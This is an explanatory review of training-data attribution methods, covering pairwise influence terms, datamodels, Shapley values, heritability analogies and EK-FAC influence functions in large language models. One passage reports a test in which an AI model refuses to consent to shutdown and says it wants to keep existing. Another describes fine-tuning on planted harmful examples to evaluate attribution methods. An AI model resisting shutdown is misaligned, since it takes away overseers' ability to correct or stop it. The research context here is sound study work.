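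In logistic regression with labels 0 and 1, the term for documents a and b equals (p_a − y_a)(p_b − y_b) times a measure of input similarity, where p is the predicted probability of label 1 and y is the actual label. If two similar inputs have the same label, their errors have the same sign, so the term is positive and the documents are redundant. If the labels differ, the term is negative, and adding both documents helps more than their separate scores suggest because together they locate the boundary between the classes.

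The correction by Basu and colleagues would not help in the θ² example, because the weights already change additively and the method uses only the slope of the test loss. When a test prediction is linear in the weights, H_q is zero, so the interaction-aware formula adds no correction and misses the doubled effect of removing ten copies.

### Tests against retraining and in data selection

Heo and colleagues compared their estimator with retraining from scratch on six combinations of dataset and model. The tasks included classifying images and predicting quantities such as the strength of concrete, and the models ranged from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small image network. They deliberately used groups of similar examples. First-order sums ranked the groups well in the easiest setting, but their Spearman correlation with retraining was close to zero in the harder ones. The pairwise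 term gave the highest correlation in all six, with a gain of up to 0.67. Adding the correction by Basu and colleagues as well either changed little or made the correlation substantially worse. Heo and colleagues' explanation is that the minimum a neural network reaches may not change smoothly with ε.

They also used the formula to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B. From about 270,000 instruction examples, they selected 13,534 for each of seven tasks, adding one at a time and penalising candidates that overlapped with those already chosen. The table gives test scores averaged over five seeds. The last column gives the best score on each task among three other selection methods, one based on gradient similarity and two on similarity between texts.

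| Task | Random choice | Additive scores | With pairwise term | Best of three others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 46.8 | 19.4 | 52.7 | 58.4 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 24.7 | 20.6 | 30.9 | 24.7 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 90.0 | 88.7 | 90.4 | 90.1 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 56.5 | 48.7 | 63.4 | 62.1 |
| PIQA (physical reasoning) | 77.5 | 77.4 | 79.4 | 77.4 |
| ECQA (common sense) | 69.9 | 69.5 | 71.2 | 71.8 |
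| SQuAD (reading) | 75.8 | 76.9 | 79.9 | 76.7 |

The pairwise term gave the best result on five of the seven tasks. Selecting by additive scores did worse than selecting at random on six, though the differences on PIQA and ECQA are within the variation between seeds. In a smaller experiment on image data, the highest-scoring examples came from only a few classes, so a model trained on them had hardly seen the rest. This may explain why additive scores did badly. Ignoring interactions can therefore make data selection worse. But the Llama experiment measures how useful the selected data are, and doesn't test whether the formula predicts the effect of removing a group from a language model's training data.

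### Groups whose members cancel out

A group score near zero can mean that none of the members matters, or that large effects in opposite directions cancel. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) analyse the individual effects that the group score adds up. For each member of a group of m examples, they compute where the weights would go, to first order, if the whole group consisted of m copies of that member. The standard group estimate is the average of these points.

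Bregman information measures how much the scores within a group vary, which their sum hides. For one test loss, it is half the variance of the members' scores. Two members with scores of 0.1 and −0.1 have the same sum as two with scores of 5 and −5, but the Bregman information is 0.005 for the first pair and 12.5 for the second. In three image models, random groups with more spread tended to have larger errors in their group scores, although the spread does not put a limit on the error.

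To improve the estimate, Choi and colleagues split each group into two clusters of examples with similar effects. The clusters' contributions add up to the original score until each is multiplied by its own factor, chosen to account for the curvature of the group's training losses. For logistic regression with 30% of the data removed, the median R² (a measure of agreement that, unlike rank correlation, penalises errors of scale) rose from 0.891 with one factor for the whole group to 0.945 with two clusters. For ResNet-9, it rose from 0.965 to 0.975.

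These figures measure agreement with the PBRF, the small adjustment to a finished model that Bae and colleagues proposed as the target for influence scores. They don't show that clustering predicts the result of retraining. The groups were also all random, so the experiment didn't test coherent groups, where interactions are likely to be strongest.

### When an ability needs thousands of texts

A pairwise formula that is accurate for removing a few documents can fail for a thousand similar ones. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with log-odds of 4 (a probability of about 98%), and each of 1,000 documents contributes 0.008 to the log-odds. Removing all of them lowers the log-odds to −4 and the probability to about 2%, which raises the cross-entropy loss by 4.00. Summing the first-order effects gives a predicted rise of only 0.14, and adding all the pairwise terms brings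 it to 0.71, less than a fifth of the true effect. For ten of these documents, the pairwise formula is almost exact.

This example assumes that the texts' effects on the log-odds add up. The missing part comes from the higher-order terms in the expansion of the loss, which are negligible for small shifts and dominate for large ones. Real texts may also interact in groups of three or more. If any one of 1,000 texts is enough to teach something, removing one or two of them has no effect, so the effect of removing all of them can't be predicted from single and pairwise effects. Shapley values, which average a document's effect over groups of many sizes, would capture such a case, but computing them exactly requires the effects of all those groups.

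When a model has fitted a document almost perfectly, the document's gradient is near zero, so its score and its pairwise terms are also close to zero. Two pages with the same phone number could both get negligible scores and a negligible interaction, even if removing both would leave the model unable to produce the number.

Some of the groups that Koh and colleagues removed contained over 10,000 examples, so the number of documents is not an obstacle in itself. But the training loss of their models had a single minimum, which retraining always reaches. For a language model, only retraining without the whole class of texts can show whether it would learn the same ability from other texts.

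## Dividing credit among interacting causes: the heritability debate

A plant's height depends on its genes and its soil, and neither produces any height without the other. Geneticists nevertheless report heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences, and they have argued for decades over what it means. Much of that argument applies to training data, because attribution scores also divide up an outcome that many causes produce together.

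### What heritability measures

Heritability describes a population, such as a field of maize in which plant height has a variance of 100 cm². Suppose researchers grew many copies of each genotype (a plant's full set of gene variants) across the conditions in that field, and the average heights of the genotypes had a variance of 60 cm². Broad-sense heritability, written H², would then be 60/100 = 0.6.

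Now give each gene variant a fixed number of centimetres, chosen by least squares, and predict each genotype's average height by adding these numbers up. If the predictions have a variance of 45, narrow-sense heritability, written h², is 0.45. The missing 15 comes from interactions, where a variant's effect depends on which other variants the plant has. With Y for the trait and G for the genotype, Lei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Heritability*, write the two as

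H² = Var(E[Y | G]) / Var(Y)

h² = Var(best additive fit to E[Y | G]) / Var(Y),

so h² can never exceed H². Breeders use heritability to predict how much a trait will change when they select which plants or animals reproduce.

### Lewontin's argument

Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 article, argues that these shares do not divide up the causes of a trait. In his example, two men build a wall. If both lay bricks, one can count the bricks each man laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin thinks it even more absurd to split a man's height into inches from his genes and inches from his environment.

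The analysis of variance avoids this problem by replacing the question "how much of this man's height comes from his genes?" with "how much of the variation in height goes with variation in genes?" The second question has an answer, but that answer depends on which genes and environments happen to be common.

Suppose one variety of maize grows to 120 cm in cool fields and 80 cm in warm ones, and another variety does the opposite. If farmers plant both equally and half the fields are cool, each variety averages 100 cm, so H² is 0. If nine fields in ten are cool, the averages are 116 cm and 84 cm. The variance between varieties is then 256 out of a total of 400, so H² is 0.64, even though each variety responds to temperature as before.

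Lewontin wanted geneticists to study instead the norm of reaction, the table of trait values for every combination of genotype and environment. In the maize example, the table has four entries, which stay the same whatever the weather. For a real example, he used data on the survival of fruit-fly larvae at three temperatures, in which the curves for many genotypes crossed.

A gene can be essential to a trait and contribute nothing to its heritability, because a variant that everybody shares causes no differences between people. A change in the environment can also completely alter a trait that has a heritability of 1. Lewontin's example is inborn errors of metabolism, which would be incurable if such changes were impossible. He called it a fallacy to use heritability to predict how well an intervention will work.

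He allowed an exception for cases where effects simply add, so that the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment. The shares then reflect how the causes work and not only how common they are. He thought people assumed additivity far too readily. Some defended it as a first approximation, like the first term of a Taylor series, but such an approximation holds only near the point of expansion. Others pointed out that measured interactions were small, but they may be small only because the population covers a narrow range of conditions. Influence functions come from the same kind of expansion, so the first defence would also be the natural one for them.

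*Apportioning causal responsibility*, a 1988 paper (Sober, 2010), begins with a case where shares do make sense. If gravity and electricity both act on a particle, we can use classical physics to work out which contributes more to its acceleration, because separate laws give the two forces and each force produces its own component of acceleration. Suppose gravity's component is 3 metres per second squared and electricity's is 2, in the same direction. Gravity alone would produce 3, and removing it would lower the total by 3. The two calculations disagree for the mortar in a brick wall, since mortar alone builds no wall but removing it loses the whole wall.

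### Documents as genes

The comparison with training data works roughly as follows.

| Genetics | Training data |
|---|---|
| Gene variant | Presence or absence of a document |
| Environment | Rest of the corpus, and the random seed |
| Trait | Behaviour of the trained model |
| Population | Set of corpora that one might have trained on |
| Additive effect of a variant | Weight or score of a document |
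| Norm of reaction | Behaviour after training on every combination of documents |

If one treats the whole corpus as the genotype, the seed is the only environment. Broad-sense heritability is then the share of variation between models that comes from their training data. Vary and colleagues measured ratios of seed variance to subset variance, which can be converted to heritabilities. Their ratio of 0.39 for GPT-2 gives 1/1.39, or 72%, and their ratio of 3.43 for a small image classifier gives 23%.

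Lewontin also distinguished between finding which of two alternative causes was responsible for a result and dividing a result among causes that all took part. An example of the first is determining whether a patient's condition comes from one rare gene or from many ordinary ones acting together with the environment. Finding which page supplied a stranger's phone number is usually a problem of this kind too. Lewontin's objection applies to the second kind, which includes measuring how much each page contributed to few-shot learning.

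### Datamodels as additive genetics

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, introduced what amounts to an additive genetic model for training data. They trained image classifiers on many random subsets of a training set and recorded how each classifier did on one test image. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the result from which examples were in the subset:

predicted result = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d.

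Here xᵢ is 1 if the subset contains example i and 0 if not, and d is the number of training examples. The formula does not use the examples' content. In the version *DataMIL* (2025) describes, each example enters a subset independently with probability p. With enough runs, the weight wᵢ is the average result with example i minus the average result without it. Ilyas and colleagues instead drew subsets of a fixed size, a fraction α of the data, and added a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.

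They measured the result by the margin, the model's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong class. They chose this over a right-or-wrong grade because such a grade discards information about confidence and is poorly suited to least squares.

On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, they trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data. They tested the formula on new random halves, training 100 networks on each half and averaging their margins to reduce seed noise. Predicted and actual margins had a correlation above 0.99. This correlation pools many test images, so it is partly due to some images being easier than others, but the relationship was also close to linear for individual images.

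The formula also worked for removals from the full training set. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 images, chosen by several methods, and compared the predicted effects with those measured after retraining. The Spearman correlation was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on a set of satellite photographs. For about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, they estimated that removing 250 or fewer well-chosen training images would make the networks misclassify the image on average. These results are much better than the influence-function results on similar networks. But the method requires training many models, and *DsDm* (2024), which uses datamodels to choose training data, describes this way of estimating them as optimal in accuracy but computationally demanding.

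As Lewontin's argument suggests, the weights depend on α. Ilyas and colleagues imagine a test photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If the subsets contain nearly all the data, every subset has many similar planes, so the result hardly varies and each plane gets very little weight, even if the planes together matter a great deal. Smaller subsets sometimes lack most of the planes, so the fitted formula can give each plane a share of the effect. But if a prediction depends on two or three unusual images, small subsets rarely contain all of them, and their effect is easier to detect with larger subsets. In one comparison, weights from 10% subsets identified near-duplicates of a test image that weights from 50% subsets missed.

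### One mechanism, three different shares

An ability that needs two texts shows how large this dependence can be. Let A and B be 1 if the corpus contains the corresponding text and 0 if not, with each text included independently with probability p. The model has the ability (Y = 1) only if both are present, so Y = AB. This can be rewritten exactly as

AB = p² + p(A − p) + p(B − p) + (A − p)(B − p).

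The first term is the average of Y. The next two are the separate contributions of A and B, and the last is their interaction. The last three terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of Y. Since A and B each have variance p(1 − p), the additive terms have a combined variance of

2 · p² · p(1 − p) = 2p³(1 − p),

and the interaction has a variance of p²(1 − p)². The total is p²(1 − p²), because Y is 1 with probability p². Dividing gives

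additive share = 2p³(1 − p) / [p²(1 − p)(1 + p)] = 2p / (1 + p).

| Chance of including each text | Total variance | Additive share | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1539 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.1875 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.0099 | 18% | 82% |

When p is 0.9, a text's partner is nearly always present, so each text seems to have its own effect. When p is 0.1, adding one text usually does nothing because the other is missing. Someone who saw only the first row might conclude that the two texts contribute almost independently, which is the mistake Lewontin warned about. Lei and colleagues' formulas also give two-thirds for a trait that needs two genes, each with a frequency of one half.

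Making one factor constant can even increase the variation. At p = 0.5, the variance of Y is 0.1875. If every corpus contains B, the variance rises to 0.25, and all of it is due to A. Lewontin made the same point about genetics when he criticized those who interpret the environmental variance as the amount that would disappear if everyone had the same environment.

The decomposition extends to any number of documents, with terms for single documents, pairs, triples and so on. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) use a version of it in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* to describe exactly what a linear datamodel learns. They also estimate how much the datamodel must miss, without having to fit it. Their estimate uses noise stability, which measures how similar results remain when part of the training set is redrawn.

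Suppose we train a second model, keeping each of the first model's inclusion decisions with probability one half and redrawing the rest. If the effects were purely additive, the two models' results would have a correlation of 0.5. For the two-text ability at p = 0.5, the correlation is 0.67 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.25, or about 0.42, because a pair's contribution carries over only if we keep both decisions. Twin studies rely on a related difference between identical twins and ordinary siblings. Siblings share half of the additive variance, but only a quarter of the variance from interactions between the two copies of one gene.

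The scale of measurement also affects how much interaction one finds. In a numerical example by Lei and colleagues, two genes and random noise add up to a trait with H² and h² both equal to 0.67. When they record only whether the sum exceeds zero, H² falls to 0.30 and h² to 0.14. All-or-nothing grading can therefore create interactions between documents whose effects on a smooth measure are additive. This is another reason to use the loss or the margin.

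### Three rules for the same ability

Suppose the full corpus contains all the relevant texts, and the ability depends on them in one of three ways. It may require both of two texts, either one of them, or any 500 of 1,000 similar texts.

If the ability needs both texts, deleting either one destroys it, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 1 and the effects sum to 2, twice the total ability. If either text suffices, deleting one changes nothing, and the effects sum to 0. With 1,000 texts of which any 500 suffice, deleting one leaves 999, so every text has an effect of 0. The sums differ from the total ability because the texts interact. The pairwise term from the previous section would correct the sums for two texts, but not for 1,000.

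The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the profits of a joint venture, always gives shares that add up to the total. If documents are added one at a time, a document's Shapley value is how much it improves the result when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. *Data Shapley* (2019) applied this rule to training data and rejected leave-one-out values because they fail conditions of fairness. Its conditions include giving nothing to a document that never changes the result and equal values to two documents that always make the same difference. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all the paper's conditions, up to a constant. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) describes it as an increasingly standard tool for judging data quality, especially in fields such as healthcare. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia,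 Dao and colleagues, 2019) points out that an exact calculation often takes exponential time, so in practice researchers approximate it.

The text that arrives second gets the credit if both are necessary, and the text that arrives first gets it if either suffices. Each text is equally likely to arrive first or second, so each gets 1/2 in both cases. With the threshold of 500, only the text that arrives 500th makes a difference, and each of the 1,000 texts has a 1/1,000 chance of being that text.

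The table compares these values with the weights an ideal datamodel would give one text if the training subsets included each text with probability p.

| Rule | Leave-one-out | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both texts needed | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Either text suffices | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Any 500 of 1,000 suffice | 0 | about 0 | 0.025 | about 0 | 0.001 |

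All of these numbers average the same quantity, the difference a text makes when added to some set of other texts. Leave-one-out uses only the full set. A datamodel uses sets of roughly one size, which the researcher chooses. The Shapley value averages over all sizes and equals the datamodel weight averaged over every p from 0 to 1. It therefore does not depend on p, but it combines situations in which the text has very different effects.

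At p = 0.5, both two-text rules give the same weights and differ only in the constant w₀, so one can't tell from the weights alone whether a text is necessary or redundant. The threshold rule is even harder to recognise. Corpora drawn at p = 0.5 contain 500 of the texts on average, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the ability is present in about half of them. A linear datamodel explains about 64% of the variance there, but it predicts a value of about 13 for the full set, although the maximum is 1. At p = 0.6, the corpora almost always contain enough texts, and the weights are close to zero.

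The Shapley value of 1/1,000 has a clear meaning as a way of dividing credit. If someone had to pay the writers of these texts for the ability, equal shares would be hard to object to. But the value follows from symmetry alone, so each text would also get 1/1,000 if all 1,000 were necessary, if any one were enough, or if each added a thousandth of the ability independently. Deleting one text would destroy the ability in the first case, leave it intact in the second and reduce it by 0.1% in the third.

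For the same reason, adding up the shares doesn't predict the effect of deleting many texts. If any 500 of 1,000 texts suffice, deleting 500 removes half of the credit but leaves the ability intact, and deleting one more destroys it. The useful explanation is that the model needs about 500 texts of this kind, and one can't infer that from any text's share. Induction heads, small mechanisms that copy a continuation from earlier in the prompt, may also arise from interchangeable texts, since they form even when researchers mask most of the training data that seems to favour them.

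### Evidence that additive effects can go a long way

None of this shows that interactions are large in practice. Bloom, Ehrenreich and colleagues (2012), in *Finding the sources of missing heritability in a yeast cross*, measured them for 46 traits. They crossed a laboratory strain of yeast with a wine strain, read the genomes of 1,008 offspring, and measured how large the colonies grew under different temperatures, sugars, acidities and chemicals. Median heritability was 0.77 in the broad sense and 0.55 in the narrow sense. Interactions between genes made up 2% to 50% of the genetic variance, with a median of 25%, so about three-quarters of it was additive for a typical trait.

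The additive part was also much easier to trace to particular locations in the genome. Bloom and colleagues found locations that explained a median of 88% of it. Finding them required a large sample. For growth in the presence of one chemical, they found 16 locations with about 1,000 offspring but only 2 with 100. They also detected 78 interacting pairs, but these typically explained only 3% of a trait's genetic variance. For growth on the sugar maltose, however, a single pair explained 14% of the genetic variance and most of the gap between H² and h².

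This is good evidence that an additive model can predict well even in a complicated organism. It answers only part of Lewontin's argument, because the researchers grew all the yeast under uniform conditions for each trait, which excluded interactions between genes and environment. Every variant in such a cross also has a frequency of one half, which corresponds to training on random halves of a corpus. Bloom and colleagues expect the additive share to rise as frequencies move away from one half.

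The two-text example is consistent with this, even though the additive share at p = 0.1 is only 18%. The ability is so rare at that frequency that its total variance is tiny, and pooling the variances at p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 gives an additive share of about 90%. Additive effects can therefore account for most of the variance across many traits but little of it in a particular one, so the average is not a reliable guide to where one ability came from.

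### Giving interactions their own share

Some recent definitions count interactions explicitly instead of assuming they are small. Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, assign a share of the variance to each factor alone and to each combination of factors. For the two-text ability at p = 0.1, this gives 9% to A alone, 9% to B alone and 82% to the pair. A Shapley division would split the pair's share equally, giving each text 50% whatever the value of p.

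An additive model can miss a cause entirely. Gao and Zhao consider two independent factors, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and an outcome equal to their product. Each factor is uncorrelated with the outcome, so a linear datamodel would give both a weight of zero, even though changing either one always reverses the outcome's sign. Their method gives 100% of the credit to the interaction.

They also argue that credit should depend on how the factors came about. If one video on a website is an unauthorised copy of another, they would credit the original alone, since the copy exists only because of it. The same distinction matters for web corpora, which contain many copied passages. If nobody had written the original page, the copies would not exist either, but they remain if a researcher only deletes the original from the corpus. These are different counterfactuals, and researchers who report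 a score have to specify which one it estimates.

Lei and colleagues apply the same approach to heritability. They imagine giving each individual a "non-identical twin" who has different genes, drawn from the same population, but lives through exactly the same environment. If Y and Y′ are the traits of the two, counterfactual heritability is

ξ = Var(Y − Y′) / (2 · Var(Y)).

Unlike H², ξ includes interactions between genes and environment. For example, a gene might make a plant sensitive to some condition, raising the trait in half of all environments and lowering it by the same amount in the rest. The gene has no effect on average, so H² is 0, but ξ is 1/6 with the noise levels that Lei and colleagues use and an interaction of unit strength. A document that improves a behaviour under some seeds and worsens it under others would be a similar case, and a method that estimates only the average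 effect would miss it.

These definitions are clearer about what they count, but they still describe a population. In the two-text example, the pair's share is 5% at p = 0.9 and 82% at p = 0.1, as before. Lei and colleagues consider this dependence on the population appropriate for a concept from population genetics.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Training data are easier to study than human genes in several ways. Lewontin thought it impossible to measure norms of reaction for complex human traits, because nobody can raise the same genotype in many environments. A researcher with an open corpus can remove text A, text B or both and train again. Four versions of the corpus, with enough seeds for each, would show whether an ability needs both texts or whether either one is enough. Lei and colleagues can only put bounds on ξ from observed data, since no two people live through the same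 environment. With a language model, one can change the corpus and keep the seed, although this also changes the text the model is trained on at each step. The number of combinations doubles with every document, so testing them all is feasible only for a few large classes of text.

When studying documents, researchers can also avoid the correlations that complicate human genetics. Neighbouring genes tend to pass to children together, and parents provide both genes and a home. Genes may also affect how other people treat a person. Lewontin describes a causal path from genes for skin colour through discrimination in hiring to low income, which an analysis of variance would count as heritability of economic success. Pages from one website may enter a corpus together, but a researcher can remove this correlation by using a separate coin toss to decide whether to include each page.

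Genetics has one advantage, however, which is that a heritability of 0.6 describes an actual group of people or plants, whose gene frequencies researchers can measure. Corpora have no natural population. A company usually trains its model on one corpus, so a researcher who builds a datamodel has to invent the alternatives and decide whether they contain 10%, 50% or 90% of the documents. The datamodel's weights describe that invented set. Influence functions don't require choosing a fraction, because they estimate only the effects of small changes to the full corpus, where a text with enough substitutes scores close to zero.

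## Influence scores in large language models: facts and reasoning

Influence functions avoid retraining, but they use the Hessian, which for a model with a billion weights has a billion billion entries, far too many to store or invert. In 2023, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* made the calculation feasible for language models with up to 52 billion weights, using an approximation called eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC). The largest earlier application was to image models with 300 million weights.

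### How EK-FAC works

EK-FAC treats each layer separately and ignores curvature that links weights in different layers. The 2023 work also covered only the feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own, and left out the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Later work has applied EK-FAC to attention heads too.

The next step simplifies the curvature within a layer. Suppose a layer has inputs a₁, a₂ and so on, and the loss has slopes g₁, g₂ and so on with respect to the layer's outputs. For one token, the gradient for the weight connecting input i to output j is aᵢgⱼ. The curvature linking this weight to the one connecting input k to output l is the average of aᵢgⱼ · aₖgₗ over many tokens. EK-FAC assumes that the inputs vary independently of the slopes, which splits the average in two:

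average of (aᵢaₖ · gⱼgₗ) ≈ average of (aᵢaₖ) × average of (gⱼgₗ).

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix has a trillion entries, while the two smaller ones have a million each. Inverting the two smaller matrices is enough to invert their combination.

The independence assumption is only roughly true, so EK-FAC corrects for it. It keeps the directions in weight space defined by the two small matrices, but measures the average squared gradient along each one directly. For example, take a layer with one input and one output, where a² and g² are both 2 for half of the tokens and both 0 for the rest. Each averages 1, so the product of the averages is 1, but the average of the product is 2. EK-FAC uses 2 as the curvature. It then adds the damping constant λ to the curvature along each direction and inverts the results.

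EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA, an older iterative solver, and much faster. The 2023 researchers measured accuracy against the PBRF, Bae and colleagues' small adjustment to a finished model, rather than against retraining. They did not test whether the PBRF captures what happens during training. They expected their scores to miss nonlinear events such as the formation of complex circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a computation together. Induction heads depend on such a circuit, so this limitation applies directly to few-shot learning.

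### More abstract matches in larger models

The influence scores in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* had a heavy tail, with a few training sequences scoring far above the rest. The tail roughly followed a power law, with scores falling as a power of their rank. But a handful of sequences did not account for most of the influence, which the researchers took as a sign that typical behaviours don't come from memorising a few texts.

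The top sequences also changed with model size. In one test, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would like to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, all the top 20 sequences shared short phrases with this answer, such as "continue existing", but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was about bishops in colonial America. For the model with 52 billion weights, the top sequence came from a novel in which a computer named Hal pleads with a ship's crew to stay. The next was about a man close to death in a desert.

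This is suggestive, but it relies on people finding a common theme in a few passages, which is often possible even in unrelated texts. Surprisingly, the larger model's influence scores fell to almost zero when a training sequence contained the same key phrases in the opposite order. The researchers also searched only a fraction of the training corpus, so they probably missed sequences with higher scores.

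### Facts against procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to compare the sources of factual answers with those of simple mathematical reasoning. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions, writing out its working for the reasoning questions. Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The smaller one also did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations.

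The researchers scored the same 5 million pieces of pretraining text for every question. Each piece had 512 tokens, for a total of about 2.5 billion. They divided each score by the information content of the answer, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that answer. This makes scores for long and short answers comparable.

A text that scored highly for one factual question was usually no more likely to score highly for another. But scores for reasoning questions of the same type were often positively correlated across all 5 million texts, most strongly for the larger model's slope questions. Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation. Some of the correlation between reasoning questions seemed to come from the way the models formatted their working.

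The researchers also searched the 500 highest-scoring texts for answers to the questions. They found answers to 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For reasoning, they found two answers with the smaller model and none with the larger, even when they counted answers whose steps appeared in separate texts. A lack of answers in the sample does not fully explain this result, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions the sample contained answers to individual steps that did not reach the top 500.

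The high-scoring texts for slope questions often showed how to calculate a slope, either in code or as a formula. Such texts ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. With the larger model, eight texts made up all 51 of these appearances, so each ranked in the top 100 for about six questions on average. In a random ranking, a given text would reach the top 100 for one question in 50,000. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models reason by combining procedures from many texts rather than retrieving stored answers.

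### What low scores can mean

Individual texts usually had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, per unit of information in the answer. The total influence also varied less between reasoning questions than between factual ones. In the larger model, reasoning scores followed a slightly steeper power law than factual scores, so the top texts held a larger share of a smaller total. This runs against the first two results, which might suggest that more texts share the influence on reasoning.

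Influence scores can be lower for a reasoning question than for a factual one, yet more concentrated in the top text. Suppose four texts score 10, 9, 8 and 7 for a factual question, and 4, 2, 1 and 1 for a reasoning question. The top text has 29% of the total for the factual question and half for the reasoning question. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over more texts. They also warn that the difference in how steeply the scores fall could be noise. For the reasoning question with the steepest power law, the top text was unrelated to the question.

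If thousands of pages teach the same procedure, each should have a low influence score. But scores could also be low because the sample missed the important texts. A sample this small can reveal a large class of influential texts but will usually miss a small set. If the full corpus had a trillion tokens, for example, the sample would cover one part in 400. It would have about a 2.5% chance of including at least one of ten texts responsible for an answer, but if 100,000 texts were responsible, it would include about 250 of them.

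Ruis and colleagues consider this possibility unlikely because the top texts were clearly relevant and the correlations did not appear in the control questions. They also doubt that a model would learn from rare texts how to subtract small numbers. This argument is reasonable for arithmetic, since examples of it are common, but weaker for abilities whose possible sources are less familiar.

Noise is another possible explanation, but random errors that differ from question to question can't produce the correlations. They would make them weaker. However, the correlations may tell us more about the model than about the texts. For two questions q₁ and q₂, the covariance of their scores across texts is

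∇L(q₁, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ C H⁻¹ ∇L(q₂, θ),

where C is the covariance matrix of the texts' gradients. In a well-trained language model, C is roughly proportional to the curvature H, so one of the inverses cancels. What remains is about proportional to ∇L(q₁, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(q₂, θ), which measures how much training on one question would affect the other. A high correlation therefore mainly shows that the model uses its weights in similar ways for both answers. That supports a shared procedure inside the model, but it doesn't identify the texts that created it.

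The recurring slope texts are better evidence about sources, although nobody retrained the models without them. Ruis and colleagues did check their method on a smaller scale, by removing high-scoring examples from a fine-tuning set and retraining a 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed random examples. This is encouraging, but fine-tuning is a short extra round of training on a small dataset, so the result doesn't settle what would happen in pretraining.

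### Poor results on fine-tuned models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reached a much more negative conclusion in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral models of about 7 billion weights using LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In one test, they mixed 20 harmful instructions and answers with harmless ones in the training set. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to new requests, and the researchers checked whether the highest-scoring training example was harmful.

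The table gives the percentage of correct identifications for Llama-2. LiSSA and DataInf both approximate the influence function. Representation similarity compares the model's internal states as it processes two texts, without using gradients.

| Harmful share of training set | Random guess | Gradient dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 40 | 50 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
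| 20 of 80 | 25 | 29.2 | 40.8 | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| 20 of 250 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |

Two of the methods did far worse than chance in the last row, which suggests a systematic error. A few harmless texts with unusually large gradients could cause such an error, and several later studies rescale gradients to prevent it. Influence functions also did poorly at matching sentences by emotion or grammatical transformation, but reached 94% to 99% on simple maths problems.

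The first of Li and colleagues' three explanations is that damping can overwhelm the curvature. If the damping term λ is 0.1 and the curvature in some direction is 0.001, the inverse is 9.9, almost the same as the 10 given by damping alone. The influence function then behaves like a plain gradient dot product, as it often did in their results. The second explanation is that it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged.

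The paper's third explanation is that changes in weights don't reflect changes in behaviour. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved the weights by the same distance, 0.13, but only harmful fine-tuning made the model unsafe. This argument is weak because an influence function depends on the direction of the change as well as its size.

The tests also assume that the most influential examples belong to the same category as the test question. This is plausible for harmful instructions, but it favours methods that select similar texts. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by fine-tuning new models on the examples each method selected. Representation similarity still did better on emotions and grammar, while all methods did about equally well on maths. Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC or pretraining, so their results don't directly contradict those of Ruis and colleagues.

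### A controlled test in pretraining

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence scores on GPT-2-type models they had pretrained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They also trained matching models after filtering out all the sentences they could find with a certain property. They kept only the test questions the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. There is good reason to think the filtered sentences mattered for these questions.

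Four of the properties were grammatical, such as reflexive pronouns ("the boy hurt himself", not "herself") and words like "anymore" that normally need a negation. With 5.6 billion tokens, filtering out sentences with these negation-dependent words lowered accuracy on them from 86% to 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. The other properties were facts, such as which country Warsaw is the capital of.

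The researchers compared three methods that differ in how they treat curvature. GradSim does not use it, TrackStar estimates it from compressed gradients, and K-FAC is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction. They scored each training sentence by its influence on the correct test sentence minus its influence on an incorrect one, then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the target property.

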